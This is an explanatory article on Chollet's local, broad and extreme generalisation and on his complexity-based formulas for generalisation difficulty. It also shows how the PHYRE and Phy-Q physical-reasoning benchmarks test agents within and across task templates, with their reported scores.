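# Local and broad generalisation as two levels for testing AI agents

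## Chollet's spectrum of generalisation

In artificial intelligence, generalisation is the ability of a system to handle situations that differ from those it has encountered before. A system generalises locally when it can handle new cases of a task after seeing many examples of that task. It generalises broadly when it can handle a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including some that its makers did not foresee. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined both terms in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as steps on a longer scale, which runs from systems that do not generalise at all to human beings. Designers of tests for AI agents have since developed a kind of test for each of the two steps.

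An agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions, and succeeds or fails by what those actions achieve. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, tested agents on the video game Angry Birds. The agent receives a screenshot, or a list of the shapes and colours on the screen, and chooses where to release the slingshot and, if the bird has a special power, when to trigger it. A task is a goal together with a rule for scoring the attempt. Here the goal is to destroy every pig on a level with the birds available. The agent practises on many levels. The source of these levels, with its particular mix of layouts, is the training distribution. The test set is a separate batch of levels that the testers use only for scoring.

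When the test set comes from the training distribution, a high score means that the agent can handle new levels of a familiar kind. Generalisation error, the standard measure in statistical learning theory, covers roughly this case. It gives little information about how the agent would perform on unfamiliar kinds of levels, where the change could be anything from a moved obstacle to a different game.

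### Skill and ability

Chollet's scale grew out of a complaint about how AI researchers measured progress. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do what would require intelligence if people did it. That definition suggests measuring AI by its performance at particular tasks. Another founder, John McCarthy, thought AI was about machines doing tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for, according to a later paraphrase by the AI evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo. Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a given task, from ability, which allows a system to acquire skills, including skills at tasks that neither the system nor its makers knew about. He treats intelligence as a matter of ability and defines it, both in words and with a formula, as the efficiency with which a system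 turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill.

In people, skill is decent evidence of ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and can use the same faculties for other things. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell assumed that something similar was true of machines, and that a program would need planning, reasoning and several sorts of learning to play chess well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with very little of this. According to Chollet, neither the machine nor what its builders had learned about making it carried over to anything except similar board games.

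Engineers can, in Chollet's word, "buy" skill for a machine with prior knowledge or with training data. When they use prior knowledge, they solve the task themselves and write the solution into the program. To show what data alone can achieve, Chollet imagines a program that is little more than a lookup table. It stores each situation it has encountered along with a suitable action, and in a new situation it copies the action from the nearest stored one. The program generalises slightly, but its built-in definition of "nearest" fixes how far, and more data will not extend it. Yet if someone can generate unlimited practice for a video game, the table can eventually cover the game so densely that the program plays it at any desired level of skill.

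Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It played a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. After OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions needed only days to find strategies that reliably defeated it.

Chollet accepts skill as the right measure when the specified task is the whole goal, so someone who wants only a chess machine should measure how well it plays chess. He also does not infer from a high score that a system lacks ability. A machine that learns may well be intelligent, but the score alone does not show whether it is, because a system that adapts well and one that has practised enormously can get the same score. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what each system started with and what it practised on.

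### The degrees

Chollet's scale sorts systems by the kind of novelty they can handle. Its lowest level is the absence of generalisation, and his example is a tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible board. This program faces no uncertainty in the game, so it has nothing to generalise to. He also puts a sorting algorithm that has been proven correct at this level. Both programs work perfectly, so the scale does not rank systems by how well they perform their tasks.

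The next level is local generalisation, or "robustness". A system at this level handles new points from a known distribution, for one task or a fixed set of tasks, after training on a dense sampling of examples. Chollet's example is an image classifier that can sort new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. He describes this as adaptation to "known unknowns". The developers do not know which photograph will arrive next, but they know how it may vary. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, in which Chollet later restated the scale, mentions camera angle and lighting. Because the developers can name these factors, they can collect examples that cover them.

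Chollet's best-known example of broad generalisation, or "flexibility", is a test he credits to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters a randomly chosen kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. The robot faces "unknown unknowns". The coffee machine may be of a type nobody on the robot's team has handled, the clean cups may be in the dishwasher, or a cat may be asleep on the counter. Nobody can list every such difficulty beforehand, so nobody can gather training examples for all of them. But the difficulties all belong to one domain, household work. Chollet's other example, a car that can drive itself anywhere without a human standing by, also stays within one domain, driving.

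Extreme generalisation drops the restriction to one domain. A system at this level handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met, across a range of tasks not defined in advance. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were biological: humans, and possibly some other intelligent species. He considers even humans general only in a limited sense. People easily find near-optimal short routes through a small set of points, but when asked for the *longest* route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. So he reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation over the tasks that fall within human experience, and does not think that generality over any task in the universe is a sensible aim for AI.

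In practice, most difficulties arise at the border between local and broad generalisation. A system can handle many tasks and still generalise only locally, since Chollet's definition of local generalisation allows for a whole set of tasks as long as the set is fixed and known. He therefore objects to collections such as the Arcade Learning Environment, a suite of Atari games, because developers know all the games and can prepare for each. New levels of a familiar game are not enough either. Chollet classes CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two video games that researchers built for testing agents, as tests of local generalisation. Both score agents on levels they have not seen, but the levels come from a generator that developers can run as often as they like.

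Chollet would accept a change to the game itself as a test of broad generalisation. An agent trains on game X, and an independent arbiter then produces variants of it. Their rules differ enough that the simplest program that plays X perfectly would not play them perfectly. For example, a Dota 2 agent might have to learn League of Legends, a different game of the same genre. The agent would keep learning during the test, and its score would depend on how much experience it needed to reach a set standard.

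The definition of broad generalisation requires that the tasks vary and that the system's makers could not have foreseen the variation. A test can meet one condition without the other. Coffee-making is arguably a single task, and the random kitchen counts as a broad test mainly because nobody could foresee what the kitchen would be like. A designer could also write twenty quite different tasks but publish them all a year ahead, so that the makers could foresee the variation. Chollet does not say how much variety or unpredictability is enough, and he presents the degrees of generalisation as qualitative. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) makes finer distinctions, with five levels of distance, from exact recall to problems that share only a general domain with the one the system learned from. It defines each level by what the two problems still have in common: the format of the solution,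 the story around the problem, the precise specification, or the family of algorithms.

### The parallel with human abilities

Chollet supports the scale with a comparison to psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people's results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests were correlated, and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained the correlation. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, now the dominant account of human cognitive abilities, arranges them in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and many narrow ones at the bottom. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same hierarchy to judge how general certain computer models are, and lists short-term memory and processing speed among the abilities the theory recognises.

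Chollet maps extreme generalisation to *g*, broad generalisation across a domain to one of the broad abilities, and local generalisation to skill at a specific task. He also puts systems that do not generalise at all in this bottom layer.

Chollet draws this analogy cautiously, writing that the scale "seems to mirror" the hierarchy. Psychologists extracted *g* from correlations across large numbers of people, and nothing guarantees that machines would show the same pattern. A person who is good at one kind of puzzle tends to be good at others, whereas Deep Blue was good only at chess. Chollet advises against using the psychologists' list of abilities as a template for AI, but he wants to keep their method. Psychologists cannot measure an ability directly, so they infer it from results on a varied battery of tasks, assuming that the people taking the test have not practised for it. If broad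 generalisation is an ability in this sense, testers have to infer it the same way, and somebody has to ensure that the system has not practised for the test.

### New to the system, or new to its makers

A test of generalisation to new situations must specify to whom they are new, and Chollet distinguishes two cases. System-centric generalisation is success on situations that the system itself has not encountered, even if its developers knew of them. Developer-aware generalisation is success on situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. The two are equivalent if the developers are counted as part of the system.

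The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about a program's score on a human intelligence test. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy puzzles (shape A is to shape B as shape C is to which of these?) like those in such tests. Suppose a developer today works out the rule behind every question in a published test of this kind and writes the rules into a program, which then answers every question correctly. The program has handled new situations by the system-centric standard, because it had never processed the questions before, but it has shown no generalisation by the developer-aware standard, because the developer had already seen them all. In Chollet's view the developer solved the test and the program merely recorded the solutions. His system-centric definition is worded for systems that learn, which this program does not, but adding a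 small learning component would not change either conclusion.

The distinction applies to every degree on the scale, but it matters most for broad generalisation, whose definition includes handling situations the creators could not have foreseen. A test no longer meets that condition once developers have studied its tasks, even if they are varied and difficult. Test designers usually deal with this by keeping tasks secret. When Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), his own benchmark of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, in 2019, he kept 200 of them private.

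According to Chollet, humans meet both standards. They adapt quickly to situations that are new to them personally, and they also handle situations that no earlier human faced. In this comparison, evolution takes the place of the developer.

### Why agent tests use two of the degrees

Tests for agents rarely go beyond local and broad generalisation. Xue and colleagues say they chose these two levels because machine learning has studied the local one since the 1950s and interest in the broad one is growing. They add that their testbed, which has fifteen kinds of physical problem, could also measure extreme generalisation. This seems doubtful, because extreme generalisation calls for tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and an agent that moved from problems about rolling objects to problems about bouncing them would still have the same slingshot and the same pigs to destroy.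 Tests outside Angry Birds face the same difficulty, since a designer has to settle what an agent will observe, what it can do and what counts as success before testing starts, which fixes most of the domain. Chollet accepted a similar limit for ARC, which he designed to measure broad generalisation rather than local or extreme generalisation.

The bottom of the scale is also of little use to testers, because a system that faces no uncertainty leaves them nothing to find out. That leaves the two middle degrees, which people do confuse. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey of agents built on language models, criticises current evaluations for treating accuracy on narrow tasks as broad generalisability. Its example is a ticket-booking agent that gets 95% of airline reservations right but does badly with hotels and rental cars. Testing the agent only on new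 flights would not reveal that weakness.

Chollet also wrote in 2019 that arguably even the most advanced AI systems did not generalise broadly. This judgement was about the systems of the time, is separate from his theory, and is now out of date. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he dates the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence (the capacity to reason through a new problem instead of recalling an answer) to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC, and 88% with far more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that reasoning models could adapt to tasks further from their training data than earlier models could, though they still needed extensive knowledge of the domain. That paper introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in one of two official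 set-ups later in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the result as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not call the model a general intelligence.

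## Measuring how far a test lies from training

Chollet's degrees of generalisation are qualitative, but the second part of *On the Measure of Intelligence* also gives formulas for how far a test lies from what a system practised. The formulas represent the solution to a task as a computer program and measure how much of that program could have come from training.

### Program length as a unit of information

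The formulas use algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string of symbols, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain nearly the whole sequence.

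Relative complexity, H(s₁ | s₂), is the length of the shortest program that produces s₁ given s₂ as input. If s₂ is a chess program and s₁ is the same program with one bug fixed, H(s₁ | s₂) is small even though H(s₁) is large, because s₂ already contains everything in s₁ except the correction.

Chollet applies this to what he calls skill programs, which a learning system produces to choose actions. In Angry Birds, a skill program would turn a screenshot into a slingshot release. Since a program is a string, one can ask how complex it is and how much of it another program already contains.

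### Generalisation difficulty

Two skill programs enter the formula. Sol is the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, the threshold θ, on the test. TrainSol is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations, which Chollet calls the curriculum. Generalisation difficulty is the share of Sol that TrainSol does not supply. Without the indices for task, threshold and curriculum, the formula is:

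GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Suppose that Sol is 1,000 bits long. If 50 of those bits are missing from TrainSol, the difficulty is 50/1,000, or 0.05. This resembles a local test, such as new Angry Birds levels in which a few blocks have moved and almost everything that worked in training still works. If 600 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.6, and the test is more like a broad one. Aiming may carry over, but most of the solution, perhaps including a rule about how birds bounce, does not. If TrainSol already reaches the threshold, the difficulty is zero, however long the program is.

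The threshold matters because a good solution can be much shorter than a perfect one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises Kolmogorov complexity as a measure for machine learning, partly because the plain measure does not naturally capture the fact that 90% accuracy may require far less information than 100%. This criticism mostly does not apply to Chollet's formula, because Sol only has to reach θ.

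Chollet uses the shortest training solution because it leaves out everything the training did not require, including information that may matter later. It can therefore generalise poorly, although people usually expect simple rules to generalise well. In his example, points on a line are labelled true or false. The training points are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true), and the test point is −0.1 (true). "True if greater than zero" is among the shortest rules that fit the training points, but it mislabels the test point. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the test point correctly.

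This version of the formula is system-centric, since it ignores what the developers built in. The developer-aware version adds the system's initial state, IS₀, to the information already available:

GD (developer-aware) = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

In the example with 600 missing bits, suppose the developers knew about bouncing and wrote 500 of those bits into the agent before training. Only 100 bits are still missing, so the developer-aware difficulty is 0.1, while the system-centric figure stays at 0.6. If the developers had instead built in 300 bits that TrainSol already contains, both figures would be 0.6, because built-in knowledge lowers the developer-aware difficulty only when it supplies information that the test requires and training lacks.

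### Priors, experience and intelligence

Chollet's formula for intelligence gives a system credit for the difficulty it overcomes and divides this by the information it had to work with. Some of that information is there from the start. Priors, P, are the share of the test solution that the initial system already supplies:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

Experience, E, covers what arrives during training. At each step t the system is in state ISₜ and receives some data, and Chollet counts how much the data reduce the part of the solution still missing:

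E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

Irrelevant data add nothing, and neither does a lesson the system has already absorbed. A system that fails to absorb a lesson, however, incurs the cost again each time the lesson is repeated. Intelligence then combines these quantities:

I = average over tasks of { ω · θ · Σ Prob(C) · GD / (P + E) }

The average is over a set of tasks that the tester chooses, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task, θ is the required skill and ω is a weight for how much the tester cares about it. The sum is over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the required skill, with each curriculum weighted by its probability, Prob(C). GD is the developer-aware difficulty.

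Suppose two agents reach the threshold on the 1,000-bit task, and TrainSol lacks 600 of those bits. The first agent starts with no relevant knowledge and gets all 1,000 bits from its practice data. This is possible because practice data can contain information that the shortest training solution leaves out. The first agent's priors are 0 and its experience is 1, so the fraction in the formula is 0.6/1 = 0.6. The second agent starts with the 500 bits about bouncing and gets the other 500 from practice. Its priors and experience also sum to 1, but its developer-aware difficulty is 0.1, so its fraction is 0.1. The two agents play equally well, but the second gets a sixth of the credit because the bouncing rule was built in.

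*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that defining intelligence as learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. It also asks how anyone could rank two learners when what they are learning has no definite endpoint. Chollet's formula does not need a constant rate, because it adds up the information a system used to reach a target skill level, θ, however unevenly the system learned. The endpoint is a harder problem, because one agent may be quicker to reach a modest standard and another quicker to reach a high one, so their ranking can depend on θ. Chollet's second version of the formula uses the highest skill each system can attain, but it may compare two systems at different levels of skill.

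### Why nobody can calculate the exact figures

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Running every program up to a certain length and keeping the shortest that prints the string fails in general, because some programs never stop and no general procedure can identify all of them (the halting problem). *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) reproduces a proof that no other method works in general either. Roughly, if a program could calculate complexity, a second program could use it to search for a string with a complexity of at least a million bits and print the first one it found. The second program would need to contain little more than the calculator and the number one million, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a million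 bits can print that string.

Testers can still find upper bounds on complexity. They can run all the candidate programs for a limited time, record the shortest one that succeeds, and lower the estimate if a longer run finds a shorter one. They can also compress a file with ordinary software and use the compressed size. Vitányi explains that with either method, nobody knows in general how far the estimate is from the true value. For example, ordinary compression software handles the digits of π as if they were random, although a short program generates them. The problem is worse for generalisation difficulty because it is a ratio. Its numerator and denominator may both be overestimated, so the result can be too high or too low.

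Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, raises a separate objection, that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Chollet repeats the usual defence that changing the language changes complexity by at most a constant. Gurevich replies that the constant can be enormous and can distort a ratio. Suppose a difficulty is 1/100 in one language. In a second language where every complexity is a million bits greater, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. The same change would push both the 0.05 and the 0.6 in the earlier example above 0.999.

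The choice of language matters even when it is less contrived than a language with a million useless bits. A built-in command for bouncing, for example, would shorten a solution that relies on bouncing, and perhaps make it much easier to reach from training. The student in Gurevich's dialogue suggests fixing one language with as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich agrees that this could work in principle, but replies that the quantities would still be uncomputable, and that no computable function can even approximate them to within a fixed error. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an earlier formal definition of machine intelligence, depends on a reference machine in the same way. It suggests limiting the machine's complexity, and reports that the ranking of some simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

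Gurevich also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with his formulas, and thinks they can serve as inspiration without being the foundation of Chollet's approach. This seems right, because the distinction between what a system was given, what it practised and what it still had to work out is useful without exact values. But a difficulty of 0.6 means little unless the tester states the language and the estimation method.

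### Substitutes that testers can compute

According to *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), complexity is uncomputable because the usual definition allows a language that can express any computation, and a less powerful language avoids the problem. *MADIL* (2025) uses a restricted language for ARC, Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. It encodes each cell of a grid in log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a 10-by-10 grid takes about 332 bits plus a little more for its height and width. It then looks for a model of the puzzle that minimises the combined length of the model and the grids described with its help. The C-Test, an intelligence test made of sequence problems, keeps general programs but uses Leonid Levin's version of complexity, which *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains is computable. Levin's measure adds running time to length,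 so a program that never stops cannot have the lowest total.

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried to calculate generalisation difficulty directly. Their tasks were everyday computer jobs, such as running a Google search, and the solutions were flowcharts built from ready-made blocks. They used the largest piece two flowcharts shared to calculate the distance between them, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The difficulty of a task depended on the distance from its correct flowchart to the nearest one in training.

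They also attached numbers to levels much like Chollet's, which had none. A distance below about 0.15 meant known variables in a known domain, 0.4 to 0.7 meant unknown variables in a known domain, and above about 0.85 meant an unknown domain. They called these cut-offs approximate, and the bands leave gaps. Their example of the middle band is a system that has learned to search Google and to save a list to a file, and must now search and save the results. But in their table of distances, search programs and search-and-save programs are 0.297 apart, which falls between the first two bands. Chollet's formula doesn't determine whether such a test is local or broad, so the tester has to choose where to draw any border.

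Venkatasubramanian and colleagues could not settle where to draw the line between local and broad generalisation, because their test tasks lay on average only 0.09 from training. They also treated priors as a constant, although the language models they tested had already been trained extensively. They acknowledged that they had no clear way to measure the advantage this gave the models.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, also measure the information a system needs beyond its training data, but they use probability instead of program length. They consider a huge space of possible rules, keep those that fit the training data perfectly, and calculate what fraction of these also do well on the test. If one in 1,024 does, the difficulty is 10 bits. The result is an amount of information, whereas Chollet's measure gives a share of the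 solution. By this measure, learning to recognise simple handwritten characters from one example each (the Omniglot benchmark) requires about 10¹⁴⁵ bits, compared with 10⁴¹ for classifying the photographs in ImageNet. They infer that designers who want hard tests should add more ways for a task to vary and focus less on rich detail.

These figures are far larger than the size of any practical model because the space of rules is vast, and Boopathy and colleagues say that the measure is not meant to be precise. It also differs only slightly between good and bad models. On ImageNet, they assign 2.06 × 10⁴¹ bits to a simple linear classifier and 2.46 × 10⁴¹ to the best model in their comparison. The measure also does not capture how an agent's own choices determine what data it learns from.

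A cruder method is to count what is new. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a test problem points for each element or operation absent from training and for a new combination of operations, with a separate weight for each kind of novelty. This score is easy to compute when the tester controls all the training data, but the tester again has to choose the weights.

Chollet did not calculate the generalisation difficulty of his ARC puzzles, and listed this among the benchmark's weaknesses. He proposed checking an approximate measure against human performance. *Fast and flexible* (2021) offers a partial check. It found that people did worse on puzzles that took more words to describe, with a correlation of −0.50 across 40 puzzles. But description length reflects the size of the whole solution, while generalisation difficulty concerns only the part that training leaves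 out. *H-ARC* (2024) found that people have more trouble with ARC's public evaluation puzzles than with its training puzzles. One possible reason it mentions, but does not test, is that the evaluation puzzles have longer underlying programs.

*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) reports a figure closer to Chollet's idea. Each ARC puzzle comes with a few solved examples, and the paper's program searches for a rule that explains them. Of the rules that fitted the examples, 92% also solved the test grid on training puzzles, compared with 72% on evaluation puzzles. This suggests that fitting the examples was a less reliable sign of a correct rule on the evaluation set, although the second percentage is based on just 32 puzzles and both depend on how this program searches.

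*ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, uses simpler proxies for experience and novelty. It measures experience by counting the actions a player takes. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions. The benchmark measures novelty by comparing solution programs. Two environments are probably too alike if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This check uses only programs that somebody has written, so it avoids the search for the shortest one.

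The check is also lenient. Suppose two environments each have a shortest solution of 1,000 bits, and 600 bits of the second are missing from the first. A joint program takes about 1,600 bits, which is 20% shorter than the 2,000 bits of the separate solutions, so the pair passes. If only 50 bits are missing, the joint program takes about 1,050 bits, which is 47.5% shorter. The pair still passes, although the difficulty of going from one to the other is only 0.05 by Chollet's formula. With shortest programs, the saving can reach 50% only when the second environment requires nothing new. Programs that people write are rarely the shortest possible, and a joint version may trim some of the excess, so the check could reject more pairs in practice. Even so, it is better suited to removing near-duplicates than to showing that a test is broad.

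## Testing within a template and across templates

Designers of agent tests distinguish local from broad generalisation mainly by using task templates. A template is a pattern from which a program generates many tasks by varying details such as the positions of objects. If an agent practises on some tasks from a template and is then tested on others from the same template, the test is local. If the agent is tested on a template it has never practised, the test may be broad, depending on how much the new template differs from the old ones and on who could have foreseen it.

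### PHYRE's two splits

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to physics puzzles. The puzzles are set in a simulated two-dimensional world of balls, bars, sticks and jars, with gravity, collisions and a little friction. The agent receives a picture of the starting position and has to make one object touch another for at least three seconds. In each attempt, it makes a single move before the simulator runs. It adds one ball to the scene in the easier of two tiers, or two balls in the harder tier, and chooses each ball's position and size. If the attempt fails, the world resets and the agent can try again, up to 100 times.

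Each tier has 25 templates with 100 tasks each. All the tasks in a template share a goal and a general strategy, but the objects vary in size, position and angle, so each task needs its own solution. *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* (2022), which reuses the benchmark, gives the proportions of the two splits. In the within-template setting, the agent trains on 80% of the tasks from every template and is tested on the other 20%. In the cross-template setting, the agent trains on all the tasks from 20 templates and is tested on the remaining five. Bakhtin and colleagues ran each setting with ten different random splits and averaged the results.

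The score, called AUCCESS, rewards agents for needing few attempts. If sₖ is the percentage of test tasks that the agent solves within k attempts, then:

AUCCESS = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ / Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = log(k + 1) − log(k)

Here k runs from 1 to 100. The weights shrink as k grows, so early successes count most. An agent that solves every task on its first attempt scores 100. An agent that always needs two attempts scores 85, one that always needs ten scores 50, and one that always needs all 100 scores 0.2.

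The main learning agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how well each possible action will turn out. It learned from the outcomes of 100,000 random actions on each training task. In the test, it ranked 10,000 actions and tried the most promising ones first. A simpler agent tried 10,000 random actions on the training tasks, ranked them by how many tasks each one solved, and tried them in that order during the test. Both agents also had a version that kept learning during the test, but this helped only in the cross-template setting.

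| Agent | One ball, within | One ball, across | Two balls, within | Two balls, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Memorised list | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Memorised list, still learning | – | 22.8 | – | 4.9 |
| Deep Q-network | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| Deep Q-network, still learning | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |

With one ball, the Q-network's score fell by about half on new templates. It still did much better than random play, so some of what it had learned carried over, though the amount depended heavily on which templates were in the test. Across the ten splits, its cross-template score ranged from 19 to 46, while its within-template score stayed between 76 and 80. The five test templates supply 500 tasks, but they are a small sample of what an agent might find unfamiliar.

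Learning during the test raised the cross-template score to 56.2. This figure is harder to interpret because each unfamiliar template supplies 100 tasks. By the time the agent reaches the last one, it may have made thousands of attempts at the others, so the later part of the test is closer to a test of local generalisation.

The memorised list scored only 2.4 within templates, compared with 13.7 for random play, even though the agent knew which template each task came from. Bakhtin and colleagues had tried to design each template so that no single action would solve nearly all of its tasks. That explains why a fixed list does poorly, but not why it does worse than chance. In PHYRE, at least, a good within-template score seems to require more than replaying stored actions.

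Later agents improved more within templates than across them. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) gives the best one-ball scores as 86 within templates and 56 across them. The cross-template score is no higher than the Q-network achieved in 2019 by learning during the test.

### One rule per scenario

Xue and colleagues adopted the two-level design for Phy-Q, their Angry Birds testbed, and took the names of the levels from Chollet. They objected that PHYRE's cross-template test may require a rule that never occurred in training. For example, if only one template requires the agent to tip over a jar, and the random split puts that template in the test, an agent could fail even if it had learned everything it could from training. Many PHYRE tasks also have several solutions that rely on different rules, so a success does not show which rule the agent has learned.

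PHYRE can be partly defended because, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, all its tasks share the same physics. An agent that had learned to predict how objects move could work out that the jar would tip, even though the split may have withheld the strategy. Withholding a strategy is a flaw only if the tester wants to know whether an agent can apply one it has practised, rather than find one for itself.

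Phy-Q tests whether an agent can apply a strategy. *Hi-Phy* (2021), an earlier Angry Birds benchmark, had already sorted tasks into a hierarchy by the physical capability they require. Phy-Q has 15 scenarios, each a group of templates that an agent can solve with one physical rule. In two scenarios, the bird has to hit the pig directly, once or several times. Four are about rolling, falling, sliding and bouncing. In another four, the agent has to pick an object or opening by its weight, height, width or shape. The other five require it to find the weak point of a structure, clear a path, time a shot, trigger a bird's special power at the right moment, or avoid hitting the most tempting target first, which would make the level unsolvable. Xue and colleagues based most of the 15 scenarios on research into what infants learn about objects, and the rest on problems that robots face in human surroundings.

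Each scenario has two to eight templates, for a total of 75. Xue and colleagues generated 100 tasks from each template by moving the objects and adding distracting ones that leave the solution unchanged. Their software can generate more.

In the bouncing scenario, which has six templates, the agent must bounce a bird off a platform onto a pig. For the local test, an agent trains on 80 tasks from one of these templates and then plays the other 20. The platform or the pig may be in a slightly different place, but the layout is familiar. Xue and colleagues repeat this for each of the 75 templates.

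For the broad test, one agent trains on 80 tasks from each of three bouncing templates. It then plays 20 tasks from each of the other three:

| Templates for training | Templates for the broad test |
|---|---|
| Off a flat surface onto a pig on a slope | Off a flat surface onto a pig on a flat surface |
| Upwards from a lower surface to a pig | Upwards from a lower surface to a big pig |
| Off a sloping surface onto a pig in a pouch | Off a sloping surface onto a pig on a slope |

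Every training task and every test task requires a bounce, so an agent that fails the test has had a chance to learn about bouncing. This guarantee matters most in the scenario about special powers, where a yellow bird accelerates if the player taps it in flight and a white one drops an explosive egg. An agent that encountered its first white bird in the test, with one attempt at the task, could not know what the bird does, so the training templates include all four kinds of bird with powers. The guarantee is weaker where the rule is vaguer. In the scenario about weight, for example, the rule is to move the object with the correct weight, but the templates variously involve rolling, falling and sliding.

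Xue and colleagues also wanted to reduce the need for precise aim. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) shows how a small change can turn a failed move in PHYRE into a solution. PHYRE's designers checked that each task had a solution that would still work if shifted by half a pixel, but an agent could have the right idea and miss by more than that. People cannot predict motion very accurately either, so Xue and colleagues concentrated on tasks where the main difficulty is choosing the right strategy.

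The code that Xue and colleagues published also includes a trajectory planner. The planner calculates two flight paths to any point the bird can reach directly, so an agent can choose a target without working out the release angle. The learning agents in the experiments instead chose among 180 release angles and had to learn from practice where each one would send the bird.

### The results on both levels

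The learning agents were mostly deep Q-networks, as in PHYRE. Some received the list of objects on the screen, known as symbolic input, and others received the screenshot. Xue and colleagues compared them with hand-coded agents from AIBIRDS, a long-running Angry Birds competition for AI. Bambirds, Eagle's Wing and Datalab had each won it twice between 2014 and 2019. Pig Shooter, a much simpler program, picks a pig at random and shoots directly at it. The first version of the paper reports these average pass rates:

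| Player | Local test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Q-network, symbolic input | 33.5% | 12.1% |
| Q-network, screenshots | 24.9% | 10.0% |
| Bambirds | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| Eagle's Wing | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Datalab | 14.8% | 18.8% |
| Pig Shooter | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| Random play | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Humans | – | 82.9% |

The final version adds learners with a component for reasoning about relations between objects, and the pattern is the same. On the local test, learners with symbolic input passed about 33% of the tasks, learners with screenshots about 24%, and the three champions 14 to 15%. On the broad test, the learners passed 9 to 14%, and the champions did nearly twice as well.

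Xue and colleagues conclude that the learners could generalise locally but had not learned the physical rules. They reason that if an agent understood bouncing, it should be able to bounce a bird in a new layout, whereas a good local score may come from a memorised heuristic that works only on tasks like those in training.

It seems unlikely that the learners' scores fell by more than half because the templates in the broad test were harder. The four hand-coded agents do not train, so any difference between their two scores must come from the tasks, and all four did slightly better on the broad test, as did random play. However, the two averages weight the templates a little differently.

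The low scores are weaker evidence about what learning agents in general can do. Policy-gradient methods, another major family of reinforcement learning algorithms, failed to learn usefully in both testbeds, so the conclusion is based on Q-networks. These always shot with the slingshot fully stretched, although one template in each direct-shot scenario requires a particular stretch. They also had very little practice. The limit given in the first version works out at 16 rounds of training per template, each with about 100 plays, while PHYRE's Q-network learned from 100,000 actions per task. More practice might have raised the scores on both tests.

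### How much of the champions' lead is direct shooting

In the first version of the paper, the Phy-Q score is the average pass rate over the 15 scenarios in the broad test, where Pᵢ is the pass rate in scenario i:

Phy-Q score = (1/15) · Σᵢ Pᵢ

An agent that passed every task in the two direct-shot scenarios and failed everything else would score 2/15, or 13.3%. Both Q-networks in the first version scored lower, and Pig Shooter came close at 12.8%. Shooting directly at pigs is the basic skill of Angry Birds, and the hand-coded agents were built with it. Having this skill is little evidence that an agent has learned anything about rolling, bouncing or stability.

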